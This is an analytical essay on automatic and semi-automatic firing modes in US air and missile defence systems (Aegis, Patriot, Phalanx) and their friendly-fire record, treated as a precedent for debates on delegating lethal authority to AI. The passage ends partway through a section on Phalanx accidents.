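# Automatic Firing Modes in Air and Missile Defence as a Precedent for Delegating Lethal Authority to AI

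## How an air defence system comes to fire without approval for each shot

Air and missile defence systems use radars, computers and weapons to destroy aircraft, missiles or shells before they reach a ship, base or city. The best-known American systems are Aegis, Patriot, Phalanx and C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), and all four can fire without a person approving each shot. Aegis protects warships and the vessels around them, while Patriot is the Army's ground-based missile system. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence (a close-in weapon system, or CIWS), and C-RAM uses the same gun on land. Phalanx entered service in 1980, the Navy commissioned its first Aegis ship in 1983, and the Army fielded Patriot in 1984.

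People who argue about AI weapons now cite these systems as precedents. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among weapons that can already select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. It criticises the political and legal debate for often treating such autonomy as something still to come. That is accurate, but its relevance to AI depends on what these systems do on their own and what people have decided beforehand.

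### One engagement, in order

An engagement runs from the decision to fire at a particular target through to the intercept. Militaries call the engagement and the steps leading up to it the detect-to-engage sequence, or kill chain.

When a cruise missile flies at a warship a few metres above the sea, the ship's radar picks up an echo. One echo could be a wave or a bird, so the computer waits for more and links them into a track, its running record of one object. A track holds the object's position, velocity, general category and specific type, and where possible whose it is, according to Bath (2020) in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, a survey from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that advises the US Navy on these systems. Machines routinely do this part alone. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* fact file describes a radar that can automatically detect and track more than 100 targets.

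The track must next be classified as an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile or a piece of debris, and separately identified as friendly or hostile. Its speed, height and path are strong evidence for classification. To help identify it, the ship can send an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will not reply. The computer can assign both labels alone, using sensor data and rules about how much evidence is enough. People can add information the sensors lack, such as a flight plan or an intelligence warning. Both Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 began with a wrong label or a false track.

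The computer then ranks the threats and assigns a weapon to each. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for technical manuals, calls this assignment threat-to-weapon pairing. It requires the documentation to describe the manual, semiautomatic and automatic forms of pairing, along with reaction times and the zones into which a weapon must not fire. Most weapons need a more precise track than surveillance provides, so the system devotes extra radar time to the target. It then uses the better track to calculate when to launch and where the intercept will happen.

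After the weapon fires, the system checks whether the target is still there. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal study of who chooses the target, notes that Phalanx can run this whole sequence, from search to kill assessment, with no operator input during the cycle. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, describes how the US military automated one function after another (finding targets, cueing them to operators, setting priorities, timing the shot) until it fielded weapons that combined them all. By then, the order to fire was one of the last steps that people still controlled.

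### Who can stop the shot

An air defence system can fire under three arrangements. Under per-shot approval, someone must act before each shot or the system does not fire. Under the second, the system fires at whatever qualifies unless someone stops it. Under the third, nobody can stop it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, calls these human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, labels that have since become standard.

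Patriot has a switch between the first two. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system on and off for more than 35 years, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator halts it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. A gun crew, by contrast, can cut a burst short but cannot call back rounds already fired.

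An operator's control over a weapon depends on the switch setting and on how much time and knowledge the operator has to use a veto. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Whether supervision is that limited is a judgement about practice, and people will dispute it case by case.

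In all three arrangements, people chose to turn the mode on and decided what counts as a target. This is standing engagement authority, which is a commander's advance permission for a machine to fire at whatever meets set conditions, until a person withdraws that permission. On an Aegis ship, the conditions are doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that the crew enters. An invented example is "if a track is closing on the ship from the north, below a certain height and above a certain speed, and gives no IFF reply, then engage." The Aegis setting Auto-Special carries such a rule through to firing with no further human action. Under the same military specification, people insert doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions.

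Sari concludes from arrangements like this that target selection is never wholly automated, because a person picks the category of target the machine looks for. The British government went further in 2018 and held that Phalanx detects targets within parameters a controller has set but does not select them by its own reasoning. But Sari does not accept that human involvement at the start settles the legal question. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one, and when the system is switched on there is no particular object to verify yet. On his reading, the duty therefore still applies when the machine detects an object.

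An officer who grants standing authority to fire has to judge a description, rather than the one object they would judge when approving a single shot, and has to guess what else might turn up that fits it.

### How many seconds there are

The usual justification for all this is time, and anyone can check it with a little geometry. The Earth's curve hides a low missile from a ship's radar until it is close. For an antenna at height h, the distance to the horizon is roughly √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Radar engineers multiply R by 4/3 because the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, a convention that RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, a repost from an electronic warfare handbook, sets out. The missile has a horizon of its own, and the two distances add up. With the range in kilometres and heights in metres:

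range ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 15 metres up therefore first detects a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away (4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24)). A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in 84 seconds, and one flying at two and a half times the speed of sound covers it in 30.

A human decision would typically use up 15 seconds of this time, according to *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001). The paper, by engineers at the same Johns Hopkins laboratory, describes the defence system the laboratory had helped to develop for carriers and amphibious ships.

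| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon (25 km) to the ship | 84 s | 30 s |
| What remains after a 15-second decision | 69 s | 15 s |
| The last 1.5 km, where a gun like Phalanx works | 5 s | under 2 s |

In their own, harsher example, the horizon is 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) away and the missile covers half a nautical mile per second, which gives 20 seconds to impact. The 15-second decision leaves five seconds to launch an interceptor and fly it out. They concluded that a person in the loop cannot work in this case and made an automatic mode a top-level requirement.

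One shot at each missile is also not enough. If a single engagement defeats a missile with probability p, then M engagements defeat it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. A ship facing N missiles has to defeat every one, so its chance of success is that figure raised to the power N. Suppose p is 0.8 and two missiles arrive together. With one shot at each, the ship stops both 64% of the time; with three shots at each, it stops both about 98% of the time. Prengaman and colleagues estimate that a defence typically needs three engagements per threat. Some can overlap, but all must fit in the time available, and the missile comes closer with each second of delay. A worked example in Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* shows that a ten-second reaction time lets a missile at the speed of sound come 3.43 kilometres closer. At 850 metres per second, a missile comes 8.5 kilometres closer in the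 same time, a third of the whole 25 kilometres.

The horizon figure is approximate. Layers of humid air over the sea can carry a radar beam past the horizon or weaken the echo so that the radar detects the missile later. A ship can also receive tracks from other ships and from aircraft, which have a longer detection range. Still, a Navy training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, puts the interval between first detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it at under a minute, the same order of magnitude as the horizon figure.

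These calculations make a very strong case for automatic firing against a fast missile flying low over the water. But a crew has time to approve a first shot against a single subsonic missile detected at the horizon, so the calculations don't show that air defence in general leaves no time for human approval.

Ballistic missiles, which come down from far above the horizon, leave more time than the naval case does. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides from MIT, gives flight times of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four for the Al Samoud. The slides also time Patriot's steps: 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 to verify and identify it, and 20 to choose a launcher and load the data. The total of 50 to 100 seconds is shorter than either flight. The slides do not give a source for each figure, so the figures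 indicate only rough scale. Hawley nonetheless says that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for direct human participation. Flight time starts at launch, the interceptor needs time to fly out, and missiles may come in salvos, which explains part of the discrepancy. But the time available is still minutes rather than seconds, so the case for automatic fire here depends more on complexity and the number of missiles than the naval case does. Aircraft usually leave even more time, unless the system has mistaken one for a missile, in which case the crew has only as long as it would for a missile.

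Prengaman and colleagues acknowledge that responding so quickly risks a false engagement with little or no time to intervene. They trace false engagements to tracks with no real object behind them, such as those caused by clutter or jamming, and to real objects that pose no threat, including friendly forces. They therefore specified how often each automatic step may go wrong, with tighter limits where an error does more damage. Launching a missile at nothing is worse than pointing a tracking radar at nothing, and launching one at a friendly aircraft is the worst error.

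### Written rules and learned ones

According to the open literature, the classic systems do not learn. Engineers wrote the algorithms, and crews enter the doctrine. The same inputs under the same settings will produce the same response a year later, and an officer can read the condition under which the weapon will fire.

With machine learning, by contrast, developers show a program many examples and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the right answers. Nobody writes down the condition for firing, and often nobody can state it afterwards. A commander who gives such a system standing authority is relying on how it behaved in tests, because there is no written condition to read and object to.

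This weakens the precedent only as evidence about misalignment, where training leaves a system pursuing something its makers did not intend. A list of if-then rules cannot fail in that way, so forty years without such a failure do not show how likely one is in a learned system. Fixed rules still do not make a weapon safe. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and a system following a perfectly legible rule can still fire on a false track. AI systems can fail in these ways too, and most of what the old systems show about how officers set conditions and whether crews step in also applies to AI.

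The older systems have also operated in easier conditions. Sari points out that militaries have mostly used them against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians, and expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and surroundings.

### What there is to go on

Manuals and design papers, like most of the sources so far, describe what a system can do and what its builders wanted. They are poor evidence of how a tired crew uses it. Accident inquiries are much better evidence of this, but each covers one accident, the armed service usually investigates itself, and none records how often the same habits did no harm. Combat records could in principle supply error rates, but there is no agreement on what the weapons hit. Experiments can isolate a cause such as time pressure, but the volunteers know that nobody will die. Policy texts state what governments permit,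 which may differ from what crews do.

For all five, armed forces classify the current settings and rules of engagement, so outsiders can learn that an automatic mode exists but not how often a given ship or battery uses it or how strictly the crew has set its conditions. Early public research on operators was also sparse. A year after the 2003 shootdowns, Bertuccelli called Patriot "virtually unstudied" as a system that people supervise. Most public knowledge of real settings comes from partly published inquiries into incidents where something went wrong.

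## What manuals and designers say about Aegis and Patriot

Aegis crews write the rules that determine which tracks the ship may fire at automatically, while Patriot crews mostly choose between modes whose logic the designers settled long before. This difference affects how finely a commander can limit the machine's authority, and unclassified documents describe the difference fairly well.

### How Aegis crews write rules for the ship

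The master's thesis *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003), by a Navy lieutenant, contains a useful description of doctrine statements. It models the eleven people who run air defence from the room where a cruiser's crew watches its sensors and controls its weapons. Instructors from the Navy's Aegis training centre in San Diego explained the jobs and how people perform them. The model uses simplified figures for radars and missiles because the Navy classifies their real performance, so the thesis is a better guide to how a crew divides the work than to how well the equipment performs.

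Without doctrine statements, a single unknown aircraft occupies much of this team. The radar controller reports its position, course, speed and height. The identification supervisor sends an IFF query and, if ordered, radios a question or a warning to the pilot. The electronic warfare officer looks for signals from the aircraft's radar, which can reveal the type of aircraft. The receiver gives only a direction, so this officer estimates the distance from the signal's strength. The anti-air warfare coordinator pulls the reports together, the tactical action officer decides whether to fire, and the missile systems supervisor launches the missile. When the cruiser defends a whole carrier group, a second coordinator and a second tactical action officer do the same for the group, and the group's tactical action officer can overrule the ship's.

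The Navy came to see this human chain as the slow part. According to Calfee's history of naval air defence, as anti-ship missiles became faster and more accurate, interceptors could still hit them, but crews could not talk, coordinate and react quickly enough. In 1958 the Navy introduced computers that shared tracks between ships, and in 1983 Aegis took the idea much further. Doctrine statements let the crew hand parts of the chain to the computer in advance.

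*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, follows Calfee in listing five kinds of doctrine. Three of them deal with identification and do not fire weapons.

IFF doctrine automatically sends the coded query to any track within ranges and bearings that the crew has chosen. Aircraft can reply in several modes. Airliners and military aircraft both answer on the mode that air traffic control uses, so an airliner can reply correctly without proving that it is on the ship's side. An encrypted mode separates friendly military aircraft from everyone else.

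Identification doctrine assigns a track an identity, such as friend, unknown or hostile, based on its location, speed, course and IFF reply. Calfee writes that crews typically use it to pick out neutral traffic, because airliners fly at predictable heights and speeds.

Drop-track doctrine removes tracks that match the crew's description of clutter, such as echoes from bad weather, before they fill the screens. This leaves the crew much less to monitor, but it could also hide a real aircraft that matches the description, and the crew would have no chance to question the track.

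The other two, Auto SM and Auto-Special, are weapons doctrine. Auto SM, named after the Standard Missile that Aegis ships fire at aircraft, is semi-automatic. In Kahn and colleagues' description, the system picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew, who then engage by hand. Calfee describes weapons doctrine that also readies the missile system, so that someone only has to press the fire button. Auto-Special fires without anyone pressing the button, although a person can still halt the engagement.

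According to Calfee, the watch team chooses the values in each statement, and the combat systems coordinator enters, activates and deactivates it. Some doctrine starts ashore, and Calfee suggested that the Navy commands responsible for doctrine could use the simulation to test changes before ships adopted them. It is harder to establish from unclassified sources who must approve a statement before it is activated. In the thesis, the captain or the tactical action officer makes the decisions and the rest of the team carries them out, so presumably one of those two approves it.

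A crew can also block all firing by turning the key of the fire inhibit switch (FIS) to red. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on US policy for autonomous weapons, describes how trading firms test new software on real market data with trading disabled. He compares this to testing Aegis doctrine with the "FIS key turned red", which lets a crew see which tracks a new doctrine statement would have engaged. The crew can also use the key to stop a system that is firing when it should not. The trading firm Knight Capital had no equivalent in 2012, when its faulty software lost $460 million in 45 minutes. But the switch is crude because it also stops shots the crew wants, and it helps only if someone realises in time that something is wrong.

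### One invented rule and three tracks

The following doctrine statement is invented, and so are all its numbers, but it uses the kinds of conditions that the public sources describe:

*If a track is within 37 kilometres, to the north of the ship, below 150 metres, faster than 250 metres per second and heading within 10 degrees of the ship, and if it gives no valid IFF reply and no radar signal of a friendly type, then engage.*

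The crew has activated it under Auto-Special, and three tracks appear.

| Condition | Anti-ship missile | Airliner | Friendly fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 37 km, to the north | 24 km: yes | 30 km: yes | 34 km: yes |
| Below 150 m | 5 m: yes | 10,000 m: no | 100 m: yes |
| Faster than 250 m/s | 290 m/s: yes | 240 m/s: no | 260 m/s: yes |
| Heading within 10° of the ship | 2° off: yes | 70° off: no | 4° off: yes |
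| No valid IFF reply | Silent: yes | Replies: no | Broken transponder: yes |
| No friendly radar signal | Missile seeker: yes | Weather radar: yes | Radar off: yes |
| Result | Ship fires | Ship holds fire | Ship fires |

The fighter is returning to a carrier on the far side of the ship. Its pilot is flying low with the radar off to avoid enemy detection, and damage has knocked out the transponder. Nothing on the ship has malfunctioned. The officers meant their statement to describe a missile, but it also fits this aircraft.

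If the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, it and the fighter close the 34 kilometres between them in about 27 seconds, and someone has to notice the mistake and halt the engagement before then. In Calfee's simulation the ship fires two missiles at each target, and each has a 70% chance of hitting. If the two shots are independent, the fighter is lost 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²).

The crew could have written the rule differently, but most changes have a drawback. Raising the minimum speed to 300 metres per second would spare the fighter but also let the missile through. Lowering the height limit to 30 metres would spare the fighter and still cover this missile, but it would leave out one that dives on the ship from higher up. If the rule required the radar signal of a missile seeker, a missile that kept its seeker off until the last few kilometres would not qualify until it was very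 close. Excluding the route that friendly aircraft use to return to the carrier would protect them, but it would also give an enemy who learned of the route a safe way in.

The condition about IFF depends on distance too. Calfee's simulation gives an IFF query a 99% chance of success within 25 nautical miles (46 kilometres) and a 50% chance between 151 and 200 nautical miles. These figures are stand-ins for classified ones, but it is plausible that queries fail more often at longer range, which would make a missing reply from a nearby aircraft better evidence that it is not friendly than a missing reply from a distant one. Repeating the query helps with chance failures but not with a broken transponder.

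The crew may have information that the rule doesn't use. Calfee's team includes a person who checks aircraft leaving the carrier and returning to it, speaks to their pilots and verifies their missions. If that person knows the fighter is returning, the crew can manually mark its track as friendly, and a better-written statement would exclude tracks marked as friendly. Under Auto SM, the same conditions would produce alerts for both the missile and the fighter, and the crew would have to tell them apart. The fighter's safety would then depend on whether anyone passes on the information before someone presses the button.

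### Patriot's modes and the Safeguard inheritance

Kahn and colleagues, drawing on the Army's 1987 manual, FM 44-15-1, describe two choices a Patriot crew makes, one about identification and one about firing. The crew chooses whether an operator (manual identification) or the computer (automatic identification) decides if a track is friendly, unknown or hostile, based on its location, speed, IFF reply and radar emissions. The crew then sets the engagement mode to semi-automatic or automatic.

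A crew can therefore approve every shot by hand while relying on the computer to identify the targets. The operator can veto a shot but may have no independent basis for doing so.

Patriot began as a defence against aircraft, and the Army added a limited ability to stop short-range ballistic missiles in upgrades from 1988. Hawley describes batteries in 2003 as in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", but Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that year's incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. Together, these accounts suggest that a battery could fire automatically at tracks classified as ballistic missiles while a person still approved shots at other targets.

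That arrangement makes classification unusually important. Army Patriot units work under an Air Force authority that controls when they may engage. In 2003, though, a battery could fire in self-defence at what the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. The computer's classification of an object could determine how much control the operator had, or whether the battery needed permission from above. If the system mistook an aircraft for a missile, the aircraft also lost the protection of the slower procedure meant for aircraft.

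Hawley regards semi-automatic mode as an ordinary development of earlier systems, slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system that preceded Patriot. Automatic mode struck him as so different that he asked an engineer at the main contractor where its engagement logic had come from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational American system against long-range ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. This account rests on Hawley's memory of that one conversation, though he was well placed to ask because he worked on Patriot's development at the time.

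Safeguard was built for nuclear war. Once authorised to start, its computer largely ran the battle itself, far above the altitudes where aircraft fly. Hawley thinks this was reasonable because commanders would accept great risks in a nuclear attack, and because little at the edge of space could be confused with a warhead. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, civilian traffic and false echoes, where classification and identification mistakes are much more likely.

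The share of targets that are friendly depends heavily on how much friendly traffic is in view. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software correctly recognises 99% of enemy missiles and mistakes one friendly aircraft in a thousand for a missile. If ten missiles and no aircraft come into view, it picks out about ten targets, all of them hostile. If 10,000 friendly flights also come into view, the same software picks out about ten aircraft as well, so about half of its targets are friendly.

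Hawley took part in studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it. Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the preferred way to fight. The early studies supported the opposite view, at least for conventional air threats, because the software was too brittle. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use automatic mode. The designers had included it because Safeguard's logic was available and a largely automated defence might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

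The Gulf War of 1991 changed the Army's attitude. Crews switched Patriot to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army was convinced afterwards that the system had performed very well. Hawley had heard several stories, which he describes as anecdotal, of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known problems of automated command systems and urged people working on Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, but by his own account his efforts failed.

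By 2002 the guidance had reversed. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's new field manual, FM 3-01.85, made automatic engagement the default way to fight with Patriot, on the grounds that very little time remains once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. The passage they quote leaves some doubt about whether the default also covered aircraft, which usually give a crew more time. Kahn and colleagues treat the ballistic missile case as an example of a wider preference for automatic engagement. But the Army may have meant the default chiefly for missiles. In that case the reversal would be less complete than it looks, because the earlier studies had objected to using the mode against conventional air threats.

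### Why Hawley calls the mode all-or-nothing

Hawley objects that automatic mode leaves out the operator once it is running. He calls it "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points", meaning places where an operator can influence the engagement logic while the system works. He still thinks heavy automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

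For example, an operator could set the system to fire automatically at clear targets but wait for approval if a track's classification had changed in the past ten seconds or the target was near a corridor that friendly aircraft use. Most shots would still be fast, and a person would review the doubtful ones.

Without controls like these, an operator who distrusts one track has only crude options, such as switching to semi-automatic mode, which slows down every engagement, or waiting and trying to abort the missile after launch. In 2003, after Patriot shot down a British aircraft, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready again. Hawley says they seem to have wanted a second look before each engagement. The system had no setting for that, so they used the launchers' standby status instead. Patriot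 shot down a second friendly aircraft under this arrangement.

Finer controls also give the crew more to watch in a fight that may last a few minutes, and they may not have time to use the extra options. Hawley himself warns that operators who supervise a mass attack too closely can hold the system back. Aegis deals with part of this problem by letting the crew make choices before an attack. They can limit Auto-Special by area, height, speed or identity while things are quiet, and under fire they have to judge only whether to step in.

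Commanders always placed conditions on Patriot's use through rules of engagement, orders on how freely units may fire, criteria for self-defence and plans for using the airspace. Kahn and colleagues quote the Army's 1997 manual, FM 44-85, which says that commanders develop such controls for each theatre of war to reduce the risk of fratricide (attacking one's own side). But many of these controls are instructions to people, so they limit an automatic engagement only if someone has entered them into the computer or is ready to step in.

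### Whether the Army trusted the machine and the Navy did not

Kahn and colleagues find that Aegis and Patriot work in nearly the same way, but that the Army tended to rely on the system and the Navy on the human operator. They argue from this that organisations can create or reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it.

The claim about the machines is only roughly right. Their broad functions are alike, but Kahn and colleagues match three separate Aegis doctrines for identification with a single automatic mode in Patriot. They also describe both automatic firing modes in the same words, as engaging threats that "meet set parameters", which obscures who sets those parameters. The watch team sets them on an Aegis ship, but if Hawley is right, Patriot's operators had much less influence over the logic. Some of the difference in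 habits may therefore have come from the equipment.

The sources also describe the systems at different times. The account of Aegis relies on a 1991 training manual and Calfee's 2003 thesis. The account of Patriot's modes relies on the 1987 manual, which dates from the year before the system's first upgrade against ballistic missiles. The technical comparison therefore omits defence against ballistic missiles, the mission that later persuaded the Army to favour automatic mode.

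The evidence about the Army's habits is good. It includes the 2002 default, criticism of training that consisted of "rote drills", Hawley's insider account, and a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which found that the Army preferred automatic mode for its speed. Hawley also co-wrote the criticism of the training, so these sources are not fully independent, but they agree, and one is the Army's own instruction to its crews.

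The case for the Navy is thinner. Kahn and colleagues note that several qualified sailors help to identify each track and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Calfee's description of the team supports this. Kahn and colleagues also quote the 1991 training manual's warning that IFF equipment may be faulty and its advice to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply. This encourages sailors to doubt the machine. But the same passage adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor who follows this advice will treat a silent friendly aircraft exactly as the invented rule treated the fighter. The other passage they quote, about sailors' never-ending training and the total commitment it requires, has very little to do with how far to trust a computer.

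Kahn and colleagues quote no Navy instruction on when to use Auto-Special, so the Army's default cannot be compared with a Navy one. Calfee's thesis presents weapons doctrine as a way to reduce human errors and reaction time, and as a significant help when a threat is fast or detected late, so at least one Navy officer saw the automatic modes as a remedy for human weakness. The Navy probably put more people and cross-checks around its system than the Army did, but the public record does not show that it was generally reluctant to let Aegis fire.

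Kahn and colleagues report that Patriot batteries tend to rely on automatic fire more than ships do, even though low-flying missiles leave a ship less time than ballistic missiles leave a battery. This suggests that time pressure alone did not decide how much authority people gave to machines. The habits of the two services are one plausible explanation. Another is that many ships also carry Phalanx, so an Aegis crew may be able to take longer to decide. A third is the Army's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, which gave its crews a reason to trust automatic mode that Navy crews did not have.

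A military's habits can also change quickly. In 1984 the Army told Patriot crews to avoid automatic mode, and in 2002 it told them to use it by default. Upgrades in between had given Patriot a new mission, but according to Hawley automatic mode was still all-or-nothing. An impressive performance in one war can be enough to change the rules for using an automatic weapon, whatever the military's culture was when it adopted the weapon.

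Patriot also shows how far practice can depart from a manual. Its default in 2002 was automatic mode, yet in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified track. Neither the default nor the mode in use is enough to establish how much judgement the operator exercised. Hawley says that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whichever mode is selected.

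### What has changed since

According to Hawley, the Army accepted after 2003 that the system could be wrong and added further checks before a battery fires. Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach operators how to question the computer's classification of a track. But the courses did not become much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly skilled.

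The largest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force stopped allowing Patriot batteries to fire without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. The automatic mode remained available, but batteries had largely lost their standing authority to engage. Hawley also points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask the Air Force first, so the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the fight. A government can withdraw a machine's authority to fire without changing its software, but if it has come to depend on automatic fire, doing so also weakens its defence.

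Changing the design is harder, which Hawley blames on the way the Pentagon buys weapons. Officials fix detailed requirements at the start, engineers build to them, and most of the serious testing with people comes just before a deadline, when there is rarely time or money for a redesign. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar argument about AI weapons, saying that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It therefore wants certification before the military awards a contract.

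Kahn and colleagues disagree, and put more weight on training, procedures and regular policy reviews. Patriot's history supports both sides. The Army and Air Force repeatedly changed the rules for using the weapon without replacing it, so the design did not determine how it was overseen. But in 2003, when commanders wanted a second look at each target without giving up automatic mode, the designers had given them no proper way to get one.

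Public information about newer software is sparse. When Kahn and colleagues described Aegis doctrine in 2024, they still relied on documents from 1991 and 2003, and both services have upgraded their systems since then. Hawley had seen operational tests of later Patriot software in which errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when the test departed from its script and presented operators with situations they had not trained for.

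## Phalanx and C-RAM: design and accident record of the automatic guns

A Phalanx crew has less to decide than an Aegis crew. An Aegis crew can write rules to account for an airliner route or a friendly aircraft's return path, while a Phalanx crew mostly chooses whether the gun is off, in stand-by, under an operator's control or free to fire automatically. Both automatic mode and stand-by have proved to be the wrong setting. In 1991 a gun in automatic mode hit an American battleship, and in 1987 a gun in stand-by did not fire at the two missiles that struck the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors.

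### A gun with its own radar and its own rules

Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, reports that the US Navy wanted Phalanx quickly, so the designers took a six-barrelled gun from fighter aircraft and built a radar and control system around it. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, a single mount holds all the equipment needed from search to kill assessment, while many comparable guns depend on separate systems. The ship supplies little more than clear deck space, power, cooling water and data on its own course.

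The Navy could bolt Phalanx onto almost any ship, but the gun worked with very little information. The first versions had no link to a ship's wider self-defence system. Phalanx also does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), so a working transponder does not protect a friendly aircraft from the gun.

According to Naval Gazing, one antenna detects an object at about 5.5 kilometres, a second starts tracking it more precisely at about 4.2 kilometres, and the gun opens fire at about 1.8 kilometres. The system takes about three seconds to react to a new target.

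Phalanx selects targets by whether they are closing on the ship, how fast they are moving, and how near they have come. The exact thresholds are not public, but two examples give some idea of them. The original radar measured speed from the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when the object is moving. A helicopter blade swinging towards the ship moves much faster than the helicopter itself, so a slow helicopter could look like a fast attacker. A later radar fixed this. When Iraq fired two missiles at the battleship USS Missouri in 1991, one of the ship's Phalanx guns was tracking but did not fire, because neither missile came close enough.

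While the gun fires, the tracking antenna follows both the target and the outgoing rounds. The computer works out how far the rounds will pass from the target and shifts the aim to bring that distance to zero, a method called closed-loop spotting. For example, if the stream is passing two metres to the left of a missile a kilometre away, the computer turns the gun right by about a tenth of a degree. With an older gun, a person would have to see the miss and correct it. Naval Gazing reports an estimate that the method makes the gun about ten times as lethal.

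Opening fire at 1.8 kilometres is consistent with the maximum effective range of 1,490 metres that NavWeaps gives for Phalanx, because the missile keeps approaching while the first rounds are in the air. The rounds leave the gun at 1,113 metres per second. If the missile is flying at 300 metres per second, they meet it after about 1.3 seconds, some 1,440 metres from the ship.

The gun must also destroy a missile well away from the ship, because debris and burning fuel from the wreck can still hit it. The original specification required a kill at least 230 yards (210 metres) away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 5.4 seconds to get from 1.8 kilometres to that limit, and the gun can fire about 270 rounds in that time at its original rate of 3,000 a minute. At 850 metres per second, the missile takes 1.9 seconds, which leaves time for fewer than 100 rounds. The first magazine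 held just under 1,000 rounds, enough for only about five targets.

### What the crew can set

The settings differ in how much must happen before the gun fires. After the attack on Stark, a Commander Urban said that a gun with its power on could fire within five seconds, but one that was off needed five to six minutes, according to a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, an unnamed official said that a gun in manual mode would not fire on its own but should sound an alarm when its radar tracks something.

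| Setting | What the gun does | What must happen before it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | Five to six minutes of powering up, then a change of setting |
| Stand-by | Has power but does not engage | Someone changes the setting |
| Manual | Finds and tracks targets, sounds an alarm | An operator orders the shot |
| Automatic | Runs the whole sequence | Nothing, unless an operator overrides it |

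Manual mode is a form of per-shot approval, while automatic mode gives the gun standing engagement authority over anything whose movement meets its criteria. Recent guns can use both modes at once. Since about 2000, Phalanx has carried an infrared camera that lets an operator aim at small boats and fire in bursts of 50 rounds. Meanwhile, the search radar keeps scanning for missiles, and the gun can still engage one automatically. The Navy has left the decision to fire on boats to a person, who can look at the camera image and has more time than with a missile.

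### When the gun hit the wrong thing

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, USS Missouri was shelling the Iraqi-held coast with the frigate USS Jarrett two or three miles away. Missouri fired chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that draws radar-guided missiles away from a ship. Jarrett's Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit Missouri.

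Accounts disagree about the rest. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* places the burst during the Iraqi missile attack early that morning and states that the gun "malfunctioned". The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it in the afternoon, during a false alarm. In this version, Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, a British destroyer mistook the smoke for a sign of a missile launch and warned the other ships, and Missouri fired chaff in response. Naval Gazing also separates the burst from the missile attack, relying on the historian Paul Stilwell for the most detailed account. It mentions one slight injury, whereas the Department of Defense reports none.

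The later version is probably right about the time. The Department of Defense was tracing who might have breathed in depleted uranium, so it had little reason to investigate why the gun fired, and it relied partly on the memory of Missouri's former executive officer. But its statement that the gun "malfunctioned" is harder to dismiss. Although a gun that fires at chaff may be working as designed, since chaff is made to look like a target on radar, chaff drifts with the wind, and a gun that properly checked for a fast, closing object should have ignored it. Neither account explains how the chaff passed that check.

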